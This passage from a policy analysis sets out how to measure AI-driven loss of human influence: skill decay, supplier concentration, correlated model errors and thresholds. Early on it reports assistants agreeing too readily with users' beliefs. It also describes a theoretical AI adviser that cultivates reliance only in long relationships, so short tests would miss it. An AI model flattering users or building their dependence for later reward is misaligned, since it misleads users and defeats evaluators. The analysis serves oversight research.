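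Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually the assistant had agreed too readily with what the user already believed, rather than inventing anything. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users regretting a message the AI had written for them. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because people who regret taking advice seldom tell the chatbot.

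The ratings need more checking than they got. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, a grader that rated everything "mild" would miss by more than one level only where the human chose "severe". Severe ratings are also so rare that a small error rate could account for much of the total. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the 0.076% that the researchers measured. A reviewer would want people to read a large sample of the conversations rated severe, with users' consent.

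The rise over time in moderate or severe risks appears in a separate dataset of conversations on which users chose to give feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. It was most marked after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to those releases. They cannot say whether the models changed, different people began sending feedback, or users came to trust AI more. A random sample drawn in the same week every year would not be affected by changes in who sends feedback. Rerunning one grader over the old and new samples would keep the ratings comparable.

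Users also gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so if a supplier offered satisfaction scores as evidence of human influence, they would be closer to evidence against it.

### How reliance might build up

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a mathematical account of how people could lose control to a system that can only give advice. The key quantity is ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one exchange to the next:

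ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message encourages reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Reliance grows fastest at the start, when it has the most room to grow. For example, if η = 0.10, δ = 0.02 and the person starts with no reliance, they follow the advice 60% of the time after 10 exchanges, and this rate levels off at 83% if nothing changes. If the system stops encouraging reliance after 10 exchanges, the rate takes another 34 exchanges to fall to 30%.

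For a reviewer, Oberman's most important prediction is that an AI adviser may cultivate reliance only when its relationship with the user lasts long enough. Oberman assumes that the system earns a reward for the user's approval in each exchange, so cultivating reliance means accepting less reward early on in return for more later. In a worked example, the system's best strategy is never to cultivate reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but to do so in sessions of 16, though the exact threshold depends on the numbers in the example. An inspector who tested a system only in short sessions could therefore certify it as harmless, and the same system with the same rewards could behave differently once it remembered its users for months.

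A cap on its influence that the system cannot alter would limit how much control people lose, and erasing its memory often enough would remove its incentive to encourage people to rely on it. Neither would undo the effects of advice that people have already followed. The model is theoretical and omits, among other things, people who use advice to form better plans of their own, changes in what people want, and the decline of their unaided skills.

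Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, do include that decay in an untested theory, which has a "surrender threshold" beyond which it becomes hard to go back to working alone. They accept that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but worry about the delay, since a pilot or surgeon who needs a month's practice won't have that time when the system fails. On this view, reviewers should test the skill and also measure how long it takes to recover.

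### Young workers and the supply of experts

Tests of current staff cannot show whether anyone will replace them, but payroll records may give early signs. Using records from ADP, a large American payroll company, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. An August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, put employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

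Their 2025 estimate controls for anything that affected a whole firm equally, such as a fall in sales, but other explanations remain possible. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and a 2022 change in American tax law made software development more expensive. Each of these could lead a firm to stop recruiting junior programmers while keeping its senior ones, just as AI might. The economists report that the pattern does not depend on technology firms alone, which weakens these explanations but does not rule them out. Fan also cites work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found falls in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI. By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found essentially no effect of chatbots on pay or hours in Danish records.

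Even if AI is the cause, a smaller intake of trainees does not necessarily mean a shortage of experts, since some occupations may have had more trainees than they needed. The intake figure becomes informative when a reviewer compares it with the number of people about to retire from the same function. This comparison requires headcounts rather than shares. According to the Russian summary of Anthropic's internal study, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical employees, but that could happen at a growing company that hired only senior people and dismissed nobody.

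### Tests, headcounts and restoration exercises

A review body could turn this evidence into three indicators for each function it followed. One is an unaided performance test at a fixed interval, such as once a year. The tester would choose staff at random and supervise them as they worked without AI on cases they had not seen. It would help to test them twice, straight after ordinary work with AI and again after two weeks without it. A large improvement would point to the sort of temporary lapse that might explain the Polish result, while little or no improvement would suggest that staff had lost the skill.

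Another indicator is the number of people qualified to work without AI, which should include only those who have shown the skill recently. For example, American pilots who fly by instruments in cloud must have flown at least six instrument approaches in the previous six months, or practise and requalify. The remaining indicator is how long people take to restore the service to an agreed speed and accuracy after the organisation switches off the AI in an exercise.

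A hypothetical benefits agency receives 1,000 claims every working day. AI settles 95% of them throughout the period shown, and claimants get their decisions on time.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims AI settles | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Assessors employed | 400 | 300 | 220 |
| Pass rate on the unaided test | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Assessors qualified to work unaided | 360 | 225 | 132 |
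| Claims each could decide in a day | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Claims the agency could decide in a day | 1,800 | 1,012 | 528 |

The agency's decision share and its service never change. Its capacity to work without AI falls from nearly twice what it needs to about half, dropping below the 1,000 claims it needs to process soon after year 3. A reviewer who received only the pass rate would see a decline of a third and miss most of the damage, because there are also fewer staff and they work more slowly.

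The table also helps show how long recovery would take. Suppose that in year 5 the agency sent everyone on a three-month refresher course that restored the old speed of five claims a day, and that half of the 88 assessors who had failed the test now passed. The agency would then have 176 qualified assessors, who could decide 880 claims a day. It would still be 24 assessors short, and if training a new assessor takes two years, full recovery would take two years as well. If the agency waited until only 150 assessors were left, no refresher course would be enough, because even at full speed they would decide only 750 claims a day.

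These numbers would be less precise in practice. If the agency tested only 50 of its 220 assessors in year 5, the true number who could work unaided might be anywhere from about 105 to 160. A restoration exercise would also reveal problems that no test of individuals can. If the agency took two days to recover the passwords for the old case system, it would decide no claims on those days and 1,584 on the other three, while 5,000 new claims arrived that week. The agency could limit the harm to claimants by running the exercise in one region, or on copies of closed cases.

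Agencies could still cheat by holding the exercise in the quietest week of the year, keeping a few retired assessors on call for it, or coaching staff on the test. To limit this, the reviewer could choose the week and which staff take part. Dismissals would be harder to deal with, because an agency that dismissed its weakest assessors would raise its pass rate while reducing the number of people able to take over. Publishing the headcount alongside the pass rate would expose this.

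### Which skills people can afford to lose

People have worried that new tools erode human abilities at least since Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Most people stopped practising long division once they had calculators, with no obvious harm. An indicator that counted every abandoned skill as lost influence would wrongly classify much of the progress of the last two centuries as disempowerment.

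Margondai and colleagues reply that AI differs from the calculator because it can replace judgement itself, because companies often design it to keep people using it, and because it can adapt to each user. Their first reason is the strongest. The second hardly applies to casework software that officials must use, and the third does not apply to systems that keep no information about their users. But we cannot tell which losses matter just from how much AI can replace.

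*Who's in Charge?* does not count losing the ability to navigate by the stars as disempowering if a person has gained GPS. That is surely right for motorists, but the US Naval Academy, which had dropped celestial navigation from its teaching, brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disable GPS. A skill can be dispensable for one function and necessary for another, so a reviewer has to assess skills function by function.

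A skill belongs on the list if people would need it to notice that the system was wrong, or to resume the work if the system failed or they chose to withdraw it. A benefits assessor, for example, needs to be able to read a medical report and weigh it against what the claimant told her, or she can neither catch a wrong refusal nor take over the case. She does not need to add up a claimant's income in her head, because any calculator can check the sum. Drafting the decision letter probably falls outside the list too, because people who can decide a case can usually relearn how to write it up within days.

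It is harder to decide whether some skills belong on the list. An assessor may never need to decide a routine claim by hand again, but deciding several hundred of them may be how she learned to recognise a strange one. Shen and Tamkin's results are consistent with this, since engineers who handed the work over to the AI tended to do worse on the quiz than those who stayed engaged with it. Until someone tests this for a given function, it would be safer to keep the routine work on the list for trainees and drop it for experienced staff. The agency should settle the list before it sees any test results. Otherwise, as the last people with a skill retire, it will be tempted to decide that the skill was unnecessary.

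## Measuring dependence on a few AI suppliers

An agency with too few assessors left to decide its claims by hand depends on whoever supplies its software. If another supplier could take over within a week, the agency can still bargain over price and terms, even though it has lost its staff's expertise. If none could, the current supplier can raise the price, change how the system works or withdraw it, and the agency has little choice but to accept.

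People often use "concentration" to cover three separate facts: how few suppliers there are, whether users rely on them for critical functions, and how quickly a user could replace them. For example, nearly every school in a country might use one company's AI to write newsletters. That market is concentrated, but a week without newsletters would harm nobody. A hospital might rely on AI to schedule operations and have ten suppliers to choose from, so the function is critical but the market is not concentrated. A small tax office might also have ten suppliers to choose from but need two years to switch, because only its current supplier's software can read its records. A measure of market shares would identify only the schools.

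### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) is the closest existing precedent for an international body choosing AI indicators. The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that could spread across borders. It brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and its decisions are not binding. For the report, the FSB asked its members in early 2025 how they monitor AI, at the request of South Africa's G20 presidency. It received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

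The FSB separates direct indicators, which measure adoption or a vulnerability itself, from proxies, which give only indirect evidence of it.

| Area | What authorities could count |
|---|---|
| AI adoption | Direct: inventories of AI uses by activity, type of AI and importance; share of institutions using AI, by size and use. Proxy: AI patents, job advertisements, spending on technology and research |
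| Dependence on suppliers | Share of AI applications from outside suppliers; incidents at suppliers; critical services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected ones; price and performance of rival services |
| Market correlations | Proxies only: number of institutions using each common model; statistical links between AI use and price movements; how autonomously AI trades or lends |
| Cyber risk | AI-related attacks; incidents inside institutions and at their suppliers; uses of AI for defence |
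| Model risk and governance | AI's share of the models institutions use; faults that supervisors find; degree of automated decision-making |
| Fraud and disinformation | Fraud cases involving generated content; false AI-made news that affects markets; customer complaints |

The FSB's closest indicator to a decision share is the degree of automated decision-making, for which it gives no formula. The FSB also offers no direct indicator of market correlations, because none exists yet.

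Its own examples show how patents can mislead as a proxy for AI use. AI's share of patent applications by the largest American banks grew for much of a decade and then levelled off over about three years. Yet American lenders' use of AI rose sharply in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's business survey. Someone tracking only patents might have concluded that banks were losing interest in AI.

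### Criticality, concentration and substitutability

The FSB tried out its approach on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Few financial institutions could afford to build a generative AI model, so many must use somebody else's or do without. The FSB describes the supply chain in five layers: chips, computing infrastructure (mostly cloud services), training data, pre-trained models, and the applications that staff and customers use. It considers chips the most concentrated layer. A few global technology companies now sell services in several layers, which makes their products convenient but more expensive to leave.

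The FSB defines an AI service as critical if its failure could significantly impair an institution's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. Authorities could identify some of these services from documents that banks already keep, such as recovery plans and maps of what each critical operation relies on. The FSB suggests measuring concentration by counting the critical services that depend on a single supplier or on closely connected ones. To measure substitutability, it suggests estimating the cost and time of switching suppliers and counting the competitive suppliers in each layer.

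Another group of indicators combines these by counting the systemically important institutions that rely on outside AI for critical operations, and measuring the share of the sector's assets held by institutions that do so. A review of government could adapt this by weighting each office by the number of people it serves.

Britain has some of the best published data. Surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside suppliers implemented 33% of AI uses in British finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most-used model suppliers made up 44% of the suppliers that firms named, up from 18%. But firms rated only about 16% of the outside implementations as highly material. Multiplying 33% by 16% suggests that about 5% of all AI uses were both supplied from outside and highly important by the firms' own judgement.

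To measure substitutability, the FSB points to public league tables of models' price and performance. In July 2025, six of the top 25 language models on one such table, LMArena, had open-source licences. An institution can keep a copy of such a model on its own machines, so the developer cannot take it away. But a league table shows only that alternatives exist, and doesn't measure the work of switching to one. A bank, for example, would have to test the new model on its own cases, rewrite its instructions, retrain staff and satisfy its supervisor.

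### What the FSB's members could not measure

Fewer than half of the authorities that replied collect monitoring data every year, and none do so more often. They disagree about what counts as AI. Even under the same definition, one bank may report a model it bought and modified as a supplier's while another reports it as its own, so two banks with identical systems can report different shares of AI from outside suppliers.

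Most of the data financial authorities have come from surveys, many of them voluntary, so the firms that answer may not be typical. Authorities generally survey users of AI rather than suppliers, many of which are outside financial supervision. A few authorities ask institutions to list their critical AI services, but they mostly rely on each institution's own judgment of what is critical. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was examining in depth how easily these services could be replaced.

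These gaps matter beyond banking because financial supervisors are unusually well placed to get answers. They have legal powers over the firms they ask, and banks expect their questions. A body reviewing welfare ministries or courts would start with fewer of these advantages. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey, which it credited to simple questions. A review body could likewise begin by asking each office which functions would stop if its AI stopped, who supplies the AI, and how long the office would need to replace it.

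### The 2026 follow-up

The Financial Stability Board's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) sets out 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. It warns that a supplier may change the model behind a service without adequate notice, so an institution might come to depend on a model it has never tested. For important and risky uses, it recommends an exit strategy, which may mean having another supplier ready or a way to provide the service manually. It also encourages joint exercises with suppliers.

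For a review of human influence, the option of returning to manual work is more useful than the option of switching AI suppliers. A bank that could switch its loan decisions from one AI supplier to another overnight would be well protected against an outage, but its staff might still be unable to make those decisions themselves. The FSB's 2025 indicators of substitutability cover switching between AI services but not whether people could do the work. The 2026 practices include manual work as an option but set no standard for how quickly or how well staff should be able to take over.

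The final version came out on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it adds that firms should set clear triggers for when an AI agent must seek a person's approval. It also drops the draft's guideline that institutions should treat AI as "synthetic employees".

Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and governs the Bank of England, addressed supplier dependence in an August letter to G20 finance ministers. According to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*, he wrote that finance's reliance on a handful of powerful technology companies could undermine confidence in the whole system. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’ to global financial*, quotes his call for firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology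 dependencies".

### Measuring concentration one layer at a time

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, while a market with 100 suppliers holding 1% each has an HHI of 100. American merger guidelines treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

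The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. If a single supplier had the remaining 12%, the index would be:

40² + 27² + 21² + 12² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 144 = 2,914

Several smaller companies in fact share that 12%. If twelve companies held 1% each, the index would fall only to 2,782, because squaring gives small suppliers very little weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is about 3.4 when the 12% is counted as one supplier.

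Applying the same measure to the suppliers' cloud providers can change the result. Suppose the largest of four suppliers with these shares runs its models on one cloud provider and the other three run theirs on another. The cloud providers then have 40% and 60% of the market, which gives 40² + 60² = 5,200, equivalent to fewer than two equal suppliers. If a customer of the 27% supplier keeps a contract with the 21% supplier as a backup, a single failure at the larger cloud provider would stop both.

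Suppliers often run their models on several clouds, so a reviewer would have to find out which ones carry a given service. The index for applications can also understate dependence. If ten software companies with 10% each all resell the same model, the index is 1,000 for applications and 10,000 for models. At every layer, the index also fails to distinguish AI used for newsletters from AI used in operating theatres.

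Failures at different layers also take effect at different speeds. A cloud failure can interrupt a service within minutes, whereas a chip shortage mainly prevents suppliers from expanding or replacing worn-out machines. Averaging the layers into a single figure would hide that difference.

### Shares of computing power, cloud services and models

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. Those two shares alone give an HHI of 5,850. The shares match a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, whose dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so counting secret or undisclosed machines could change them. They also describe where the machines are, which may differ from who owns or uses them. A Brazilian ministry that rents an American model running in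 a data centre in São Paulo depends on an American company even though the computers are in Brazil.

Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29% of worldwide spending on cloud services in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Including the many smaller providers, the index is roughly 1,500, below the American line for high concentration. But in British finance, the three largest cloud providers account for about three-quarters of use, which puts the index at 1,875 or more even if their shares are equal. A global index can understate the dependence of one sector in one country.

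The figures for AI models differ even more. The British survey's 44% for the top three suppliers implies a concentration index that could be as low as about 650, against more than 2,700 on Menlo's estimate. The British figure counts how often firms named a supplier of any kind of AI model, while Menlo's measures spending on language models alone. Both are valid, but a review that switched from the British figure to Menlo's would record a large rise in concentration that had not happened.

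The European Union has gone furthest in using such measures to draw up a legal list of critical providers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial institutions to register their technology contracts, and lets European supervisors designate critical providers and oversee them directly. The criteria include the effect of a large failure at the provider, the importance of the institutions that rely on it, their reliance on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. The supervisors published their first list in November 2025, naming 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as IBM, Oracle, Bloomberg and several telecoms and consulting firms.

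No company that mainly develops AI models is on the list. That fits the British finding that most AI from outside suppliers was not yet vital, though a bank that uses a model through Microsoft or Amazon may appear only as their customer. A government could draw up a similar list for its own offices, using the same compulsory register of contracts and assessing importance separately from ease of replacement.

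### When many institutions make the same mistake

If several institutions use the same model, they share its mistakes as well as its outages. Two systems' errors are correlated when each is more likely to be wrong on cases the other gets wrong.

Suppose that three banks' AI systems each wrongly reject 5% of creditworthy applicants, and that 100,000 creditworthy people apply to all three. If the systems' errors are unrelated, all three banks reject about 13 of these people (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%). If the banks all use one model in the same way, they all reject the same 5,000 people. Each bank's error rate is 5% in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference.

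Public institutions can have the same problem. If the invented welfare ministry and its appeals tribunal use the same model, the tribunal may repeat the mistake that an applicant is appealing against.

Buying from different suppliers helps less than it seems to, because their models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Similar training data may be part of the cause.

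The FSB worries about the same effect in markets, where trading systems that react alike could all sell at once and deepen a fall in prices. It reports little evidence of this so far, and few of its members monitor it. One proposed proxy is the number of institutions using each common model, but this would miss banks whose different models make the same mistakes.

The planted errors used to test human reviewers could also measure dependence more directly. An international reviewer could give the same 10,000 cases with known answers to the systems that two institutions use. When each system gets 500 wrong, they would share about 25 errors if their errors were independent and all 500 if the systems were identical. Sharing 300 would mean that having two suppliers gave much less protection than it appeared to. Some cases are hard for everyone, so experienced people should decide a sample as well.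 If they make the same mistakes, the institutions would have shared those errors before they used AI.

### What interruptions show about replacing a supplier

Real failures show what users do when a supplier stops, while a survey can only record what they think they would do. Ten days after the FSB published its indicators, a fault in the software that manages internet addresses for an Amazon database in northern Virginia disrupted cloud services for about 15 hours. Snapchat and many other apps stopped working, and the fault caused problems as far away as Britain, including at Lloyds Bank and the tax authority.

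On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft caused an outage of about eight hours. Alaska Airlines sent passengers who could not check in online to its airport desks. The Scottish Parliament postponed votes on a land reform bill when its electronic voting system failed, and a parliamentary source told the BBC that the Microsoft outage was the likely cause. Counting 129 members' votes doesn't require a cloud provider, so the parliament seems to have lacked a manual fallback ready to use.

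On 18 November an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites. ChatGPT and Claude both became hard to reach, so some people who kept one as a backup for the other lost both. The list of critical providers that Europe's supervisors published the same day did not include Cloudflare.

Most users in these cases waited. This doesn't prove that they could not have switched suppliers, because waiting is usually easier than switching when a failure lasts only a few hours. Short failures are better evidence of which functions stop and whether staff can carry on by other means. A working paper that the FSB cites, *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024), found that ChatGPT outages were associated with differences in trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices.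 This suggests that enough investors relied on ChatGPT without replacing it at once for the effect to show in the market.

Evidence about switching AI suppliers has to come from cases where the old supplier will not return. In February 2026 President Trump told US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over the company's limits on military use. Agencies such as the Defense Department got six months to phase them out. Reuters reported within days that the State Department had moved its in-house chatbot to an OpenAI model.

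The contrast is unsurprising, since a general chatbot is much easier to replace than a model that engineers have built into military systems. But politicians set the six-month deadline, so it doesn't measure how long replacement takes, and Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court. A reviewer would want to know how long each agency actually took and which tasks it dropped.

Governments can also limit access to a working model. The Straits Times reports that the US administration closely controlled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 and at one point restricted it to American nationals. A foreign bank excluded in this way might have several suppliers that are all subject to the same government. The FSB's proposed indicator of exposure to AI services in particular countries would reveal this, but an index of company shares would not.

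A reviewer could make such cases comparable by recording how long each interruption stopped the function, whether users waited, changed supplier or did the work themselves, and how much work they never caught up on. The reviewer could collect the same information in restoration exercises by choosing which supplier to switch off.

### Losing influence to AI or to other people

People run the companies that supply AI, so if a supplier doubles its price and a ministry has to pay, the ministry has lost influence to the supplier's managers and owners. In the case of the restriction on Mythos, influence was lost to the American officials who decided it. Monopolies and export controls are much older than AI, and governments already have remedies for them, such as competition law, price regulation and public ownership.

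Some alignment researchers expect the old problem of concentrated power to remain even if AI is well behaved. Kulveit and colleagues also expect power to concentrate, so a rising concentration index cannot distinguish between the two accounts. A proposed AI Power Disparity Index, which would measure how much power different actors have over AI, would have the same limitation.

Someone who can't get a decision changed has less influence whether the obstacle is a software company in another country or a model that nobody controls, so the difference may not matter much to the claimant. It matters to a reviewer because the remedies are different. Breaking up a monopoly would not help if each of the new companies sold a model with the same errors.

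Correlated error comes closest to a loss of influence to AI itself. No manager at the supplier chose the 5,000 people whom all three banks rejected, and the supplier may not know about them. The supplier could retrain the model if somebody told it, but until then no person controls the model's power over those applicants. In the Mythos restriction, by contrast, identifiable officials made a decision that others could challenge.

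Dependence on a company can also become dependence on AI if the company's staff hand over their work to AI. Anthropic's staff still supervise the research that Claude leads. If that supervision became a formality, ministries using Claude would still sign contracts with people, but those people would have less say over what they were selling. The decision-share and unaided-skill indicators would therefore be worth applying to the largest suppliers as well as their customers, and outside evaluators would have to collect the data.

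For each critical function, a reviewer could record who can change the system's behaviour, who can withdraw it, and who can explain and reverse a particular decision. At the imaginary benefits agency, the supplier's engineers can change the system, and the supplier or the minister can end the contract. If nobody at the agency or the supplier can explain why the software refused a claim, the reviewer would leave the last entry blank. A more competitive market would not solve that problem.

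## Setting baselines and thresholds and combining the indicators

Suppose a reviewer finds that officials in one country effectively review 61% of benefits decisions. That share might be falling sharply, or it might be rising because a country that always relied on software is now hiring more assessors. The reviewer needs a baseline to tell which, and a threshold to decide whether the figure calls for a response. A body that follows several indicators must also decide whether to merge them into one score. Each of these choices can change the conclusion even when the data stay the same.

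### A date, a level or a rate of change

In an imaginary country, the share of benefits decisions that got effective human review was 90% in 2018, 84% in 2021, 72% in 2024, 64% in 2027 and 61% in 2030. The verdict in 2030 depends on the baseline, because the share has fallen 29 percentage points since 2018 but only 3 since 2027.

| Baseline | Comparison | Likely verdict in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The year 2018 | 90% then, 61% now | Nearly a third of effective review has gone |
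| The year 2027, when reviews began | 64% then, 61% now | Little has changed |
| A minimum level of 50% | 61% now | The country passes |
| The rate of change | 12 points lost in 2021–24, 3 points in 2027–30 | The decline is nearly over |

A review body that uses its first review as the baseline would treat everything people had already lost as normal. A new body will be tempted to do this because it has no consistent data from earlier years. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the same mistake among his colleagues, each generation of whom took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural level. Reviewers can partly avoid it by reconstructing earlier values from old case files and staff lists, though few offices recorded how long an official spent on each case.

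An early baseline date can also skew the comparison. The pandemic closed many offices in 2020, so an average over several years would be safer than any single year. Earlier service also had faults, and a claimant in 2018 might have waited months for a decision from a tired official who misread her file.

A minimum level avoids arguments about which baseline date to use, but someone has to justify the number. A rate of change gives the earliest warning, but it would show nothing wrong in a country that lost the function a decade ago. A sensible approach would be to publish both the change since a fixed date and the recent rate, and to explain any case where they lead to different conclusions.

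### Fitting a threshold to past crises

Banking supervisors have a threshold that researchers fitted to data. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, publishes a credit-to-GDP gap for several dozen economies. The gap is total credit to households and firms as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 138%, the gap is 12 points.

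BIS researchers tested many thresholds against several decades of banking crises. For each threshold, they counted the crises that followed a warning within about three years, the crises that came without one, and the warnings that no crisis followed. They looked for the threshold that gave the fewest false warnings while catching at least two-thirds of the crises. Under Basel III, the international bank rules, the guide for extra capital starts at a gap of 2 points and reaches its maximum, 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, at 10 points. A gap of 6 points would suggest 1.25%.

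Even with this much evidence, regulators treat the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide and make the final decision themselves. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl of the US Federal Reserve found that revisions to the US gap were often as large as the gap itself, so a supervisor could have acted on a gap that later data erased.

The method is also better at detecting a boom than a slow loss, because it limits how quickly the trend's slope can change but not how steep the slope can be. If effective review had fallen by exactly two points a year throughout the series, the trend would fall with it and the gap would be zero, even after 20 years and a loss of 40 points.

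### Setting a threshold without past crises

Nobody can fit a threshold for gradual disempowerment to past cases, because no country is known to have gone through it. The remaining options are to derive thresholds from a principle or to set them by judgement.

Some thresholds can be calculated without having observed a failure. Take the benefits agency that receives 1,000 claims a day. If its staff could decide fewer than 1,000 a day without AI, the backlog would grow for as long as the software was off, so 1,000 is a natural limit. The warning has to come earlier because new assessors take time to train. If training takes two years and unaided capacity is falling by 250 claims a day each year, the agency needs to start recruiting while its staff can still decide 1,500 a day.

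Other principles give less usable thresholds. A body might hold that nobody should lose a benefit unless a person with the power to change the decision has considered the case. That sets the threshold at zero unreviewed cases, which every large office would fail to meet because staff make mistakes. If the body allows some mistakes, it has to judge how many.

### False alarms across 193 states

Indicators contain errors, so some states will cross any threshold by accident. Suppose the threshold has a 5% error rate, meaning that it flags one in 20 of the states where nothing has changed. If nothing had changed in any of the UN's 193 member states, the expected number of false alarms at each review would be:

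0.05 × 193 = 9.65, or about ten

The chance of getting through a review without any would be about 1 in 20,000.

Real cases would be hard to tell from false alarms. Suppose five of 193 states have really lost influence, and an indicator with a 5% false alarm rate detects four of them. It would also flag about nine of the other 188, so fewer than a third of the 13 flagged states would be real cases. Adding indicators makes this worse if crossing any one threshold is enough to flag a state. With ten indicators whose errors are unrelated, a state where nothing has changed has a 40% chance of crossing at least one threshold (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If nothing had changed in any of the 193 states, about 77 would still be flagged.

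A stricter threshold, with an error rate of 0.5%, would bring the count down to about one false alarm per review. But if measurement errors follow a bell curve, a decline that the 5% threshold catches 80% of the time would set off the stricter one only 46% of the time. Acting only after a state crosses the threshold at two reviews in a row would reduce false alarms if errors were unrelated from one review to the next, but a badly worded question produces the same error every time. Waiting for the second review would also delay action by one review interval.

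How much false alarms matter depends on what the body does in response. Ten false alarms per review would be tolerable if each led only to a follow-up inspection. If each led the body to accuse a government, the accused governments would soon stop cooperating.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

Merging the indicators into a composite index is one way to avoid setting ten separate thresholds. The nearest proposal is *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025), which calls for an index that tracks how AI changes the balance of power between academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. The paper points to the Human Development Index, which helped to widen economic debate beyond income.

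The proposal rests on the political scientist Robert Dahl's account of power as a relation in which one actor gets another to do something. For each pair, such as a technology company and a university, the index would record the company's resources (its bases of power), the means by which it uses them, which parts of the university's behaviour it can affect (the scope), and how much it changes the probability of each response (the degree). It would also record the cost to the company of exerting influence and the cost to the university of complying. With six entries for each of the 12 one-way relationships among four groups, the index would need 72 entries, or 936 if it divided the technology sector into ten actors.

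Kim and colleagues treat power here as a relation between two actors, so they call it "futile" to measure one actor's power over all the others with a single absolute number. An actor's relationships could in theory be added up, but they caution that strength in one dimension may not be comparable with strength in another. They would publish a profile of each actor, the pairwise assessments and a written report. The index has no scores yet, and it would have no threshold, because they set no ideal balance of power and think governments, for example, should have more power over regulation than companies do.

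A more basic problem for a review of human influence is that the index defines power only in terms of relations among human actors, so a company that handed all its decisions to AI would appear as powerful as before. Moon and Boudreaux propose counting the people and AI systems in decisive coalitions, which addresses this problem directly.

### Ten steps to a composite index

Kim and colleagues follow a 2008 handbook on composite indicators from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The right-hand column of this table applies the handbook's ten recommended steps to an index of human influence.

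| Step | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| 1. Theoretical framework | Define human influence and its parts |
| 2. Data selection | Choose indicators, such as unaided pass rates |
| 3. Imputation of missing data | Estimate values for states that did not report them |
| 4. Multivariate analysis | Check whether two indicators measure the same thing |
| 5. Normalisation | Put percentages, days and headcounts on one scale |
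| 6. Weighting and aggregation | Decide how much each indicator counts and how to merge them |
| 7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis | Recalculate with other reasonable choices and see which results change |
| 8. Back to the data | Trace a good or bad score to the indicators behind it |
| 9. Links to other indicators | Compare the index with related ones, such as measures of democracy |
| 10. Visualisation | Present the results clearly |

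Kim and colleagues have taken only the first step, and several of the later steps can undo a careful choice of baseline. For example, a common way to normalise gives the worst country a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. Three countries with unaided pass rates of 60%, 75% and 90% would score 0, 0.5 and 1. If the worst country's rate fell to 30%, the middle country's score would rise to 0.75 although its own staff were no better. If all three rates fell by 20 points, no score would change, so the scores would not show a worldwide loss of skill. Scaling against fixed values, such as the rates in the baseline year, avoids both problems.

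### Three ways to combine the same scores

Suppose a country scores 0.9 for effective human review, 0.9 for how easily it can replace its AI suppliers, and 0.1 for its staff's capacity to work without AI. The body could combine the scores in at least three ways:

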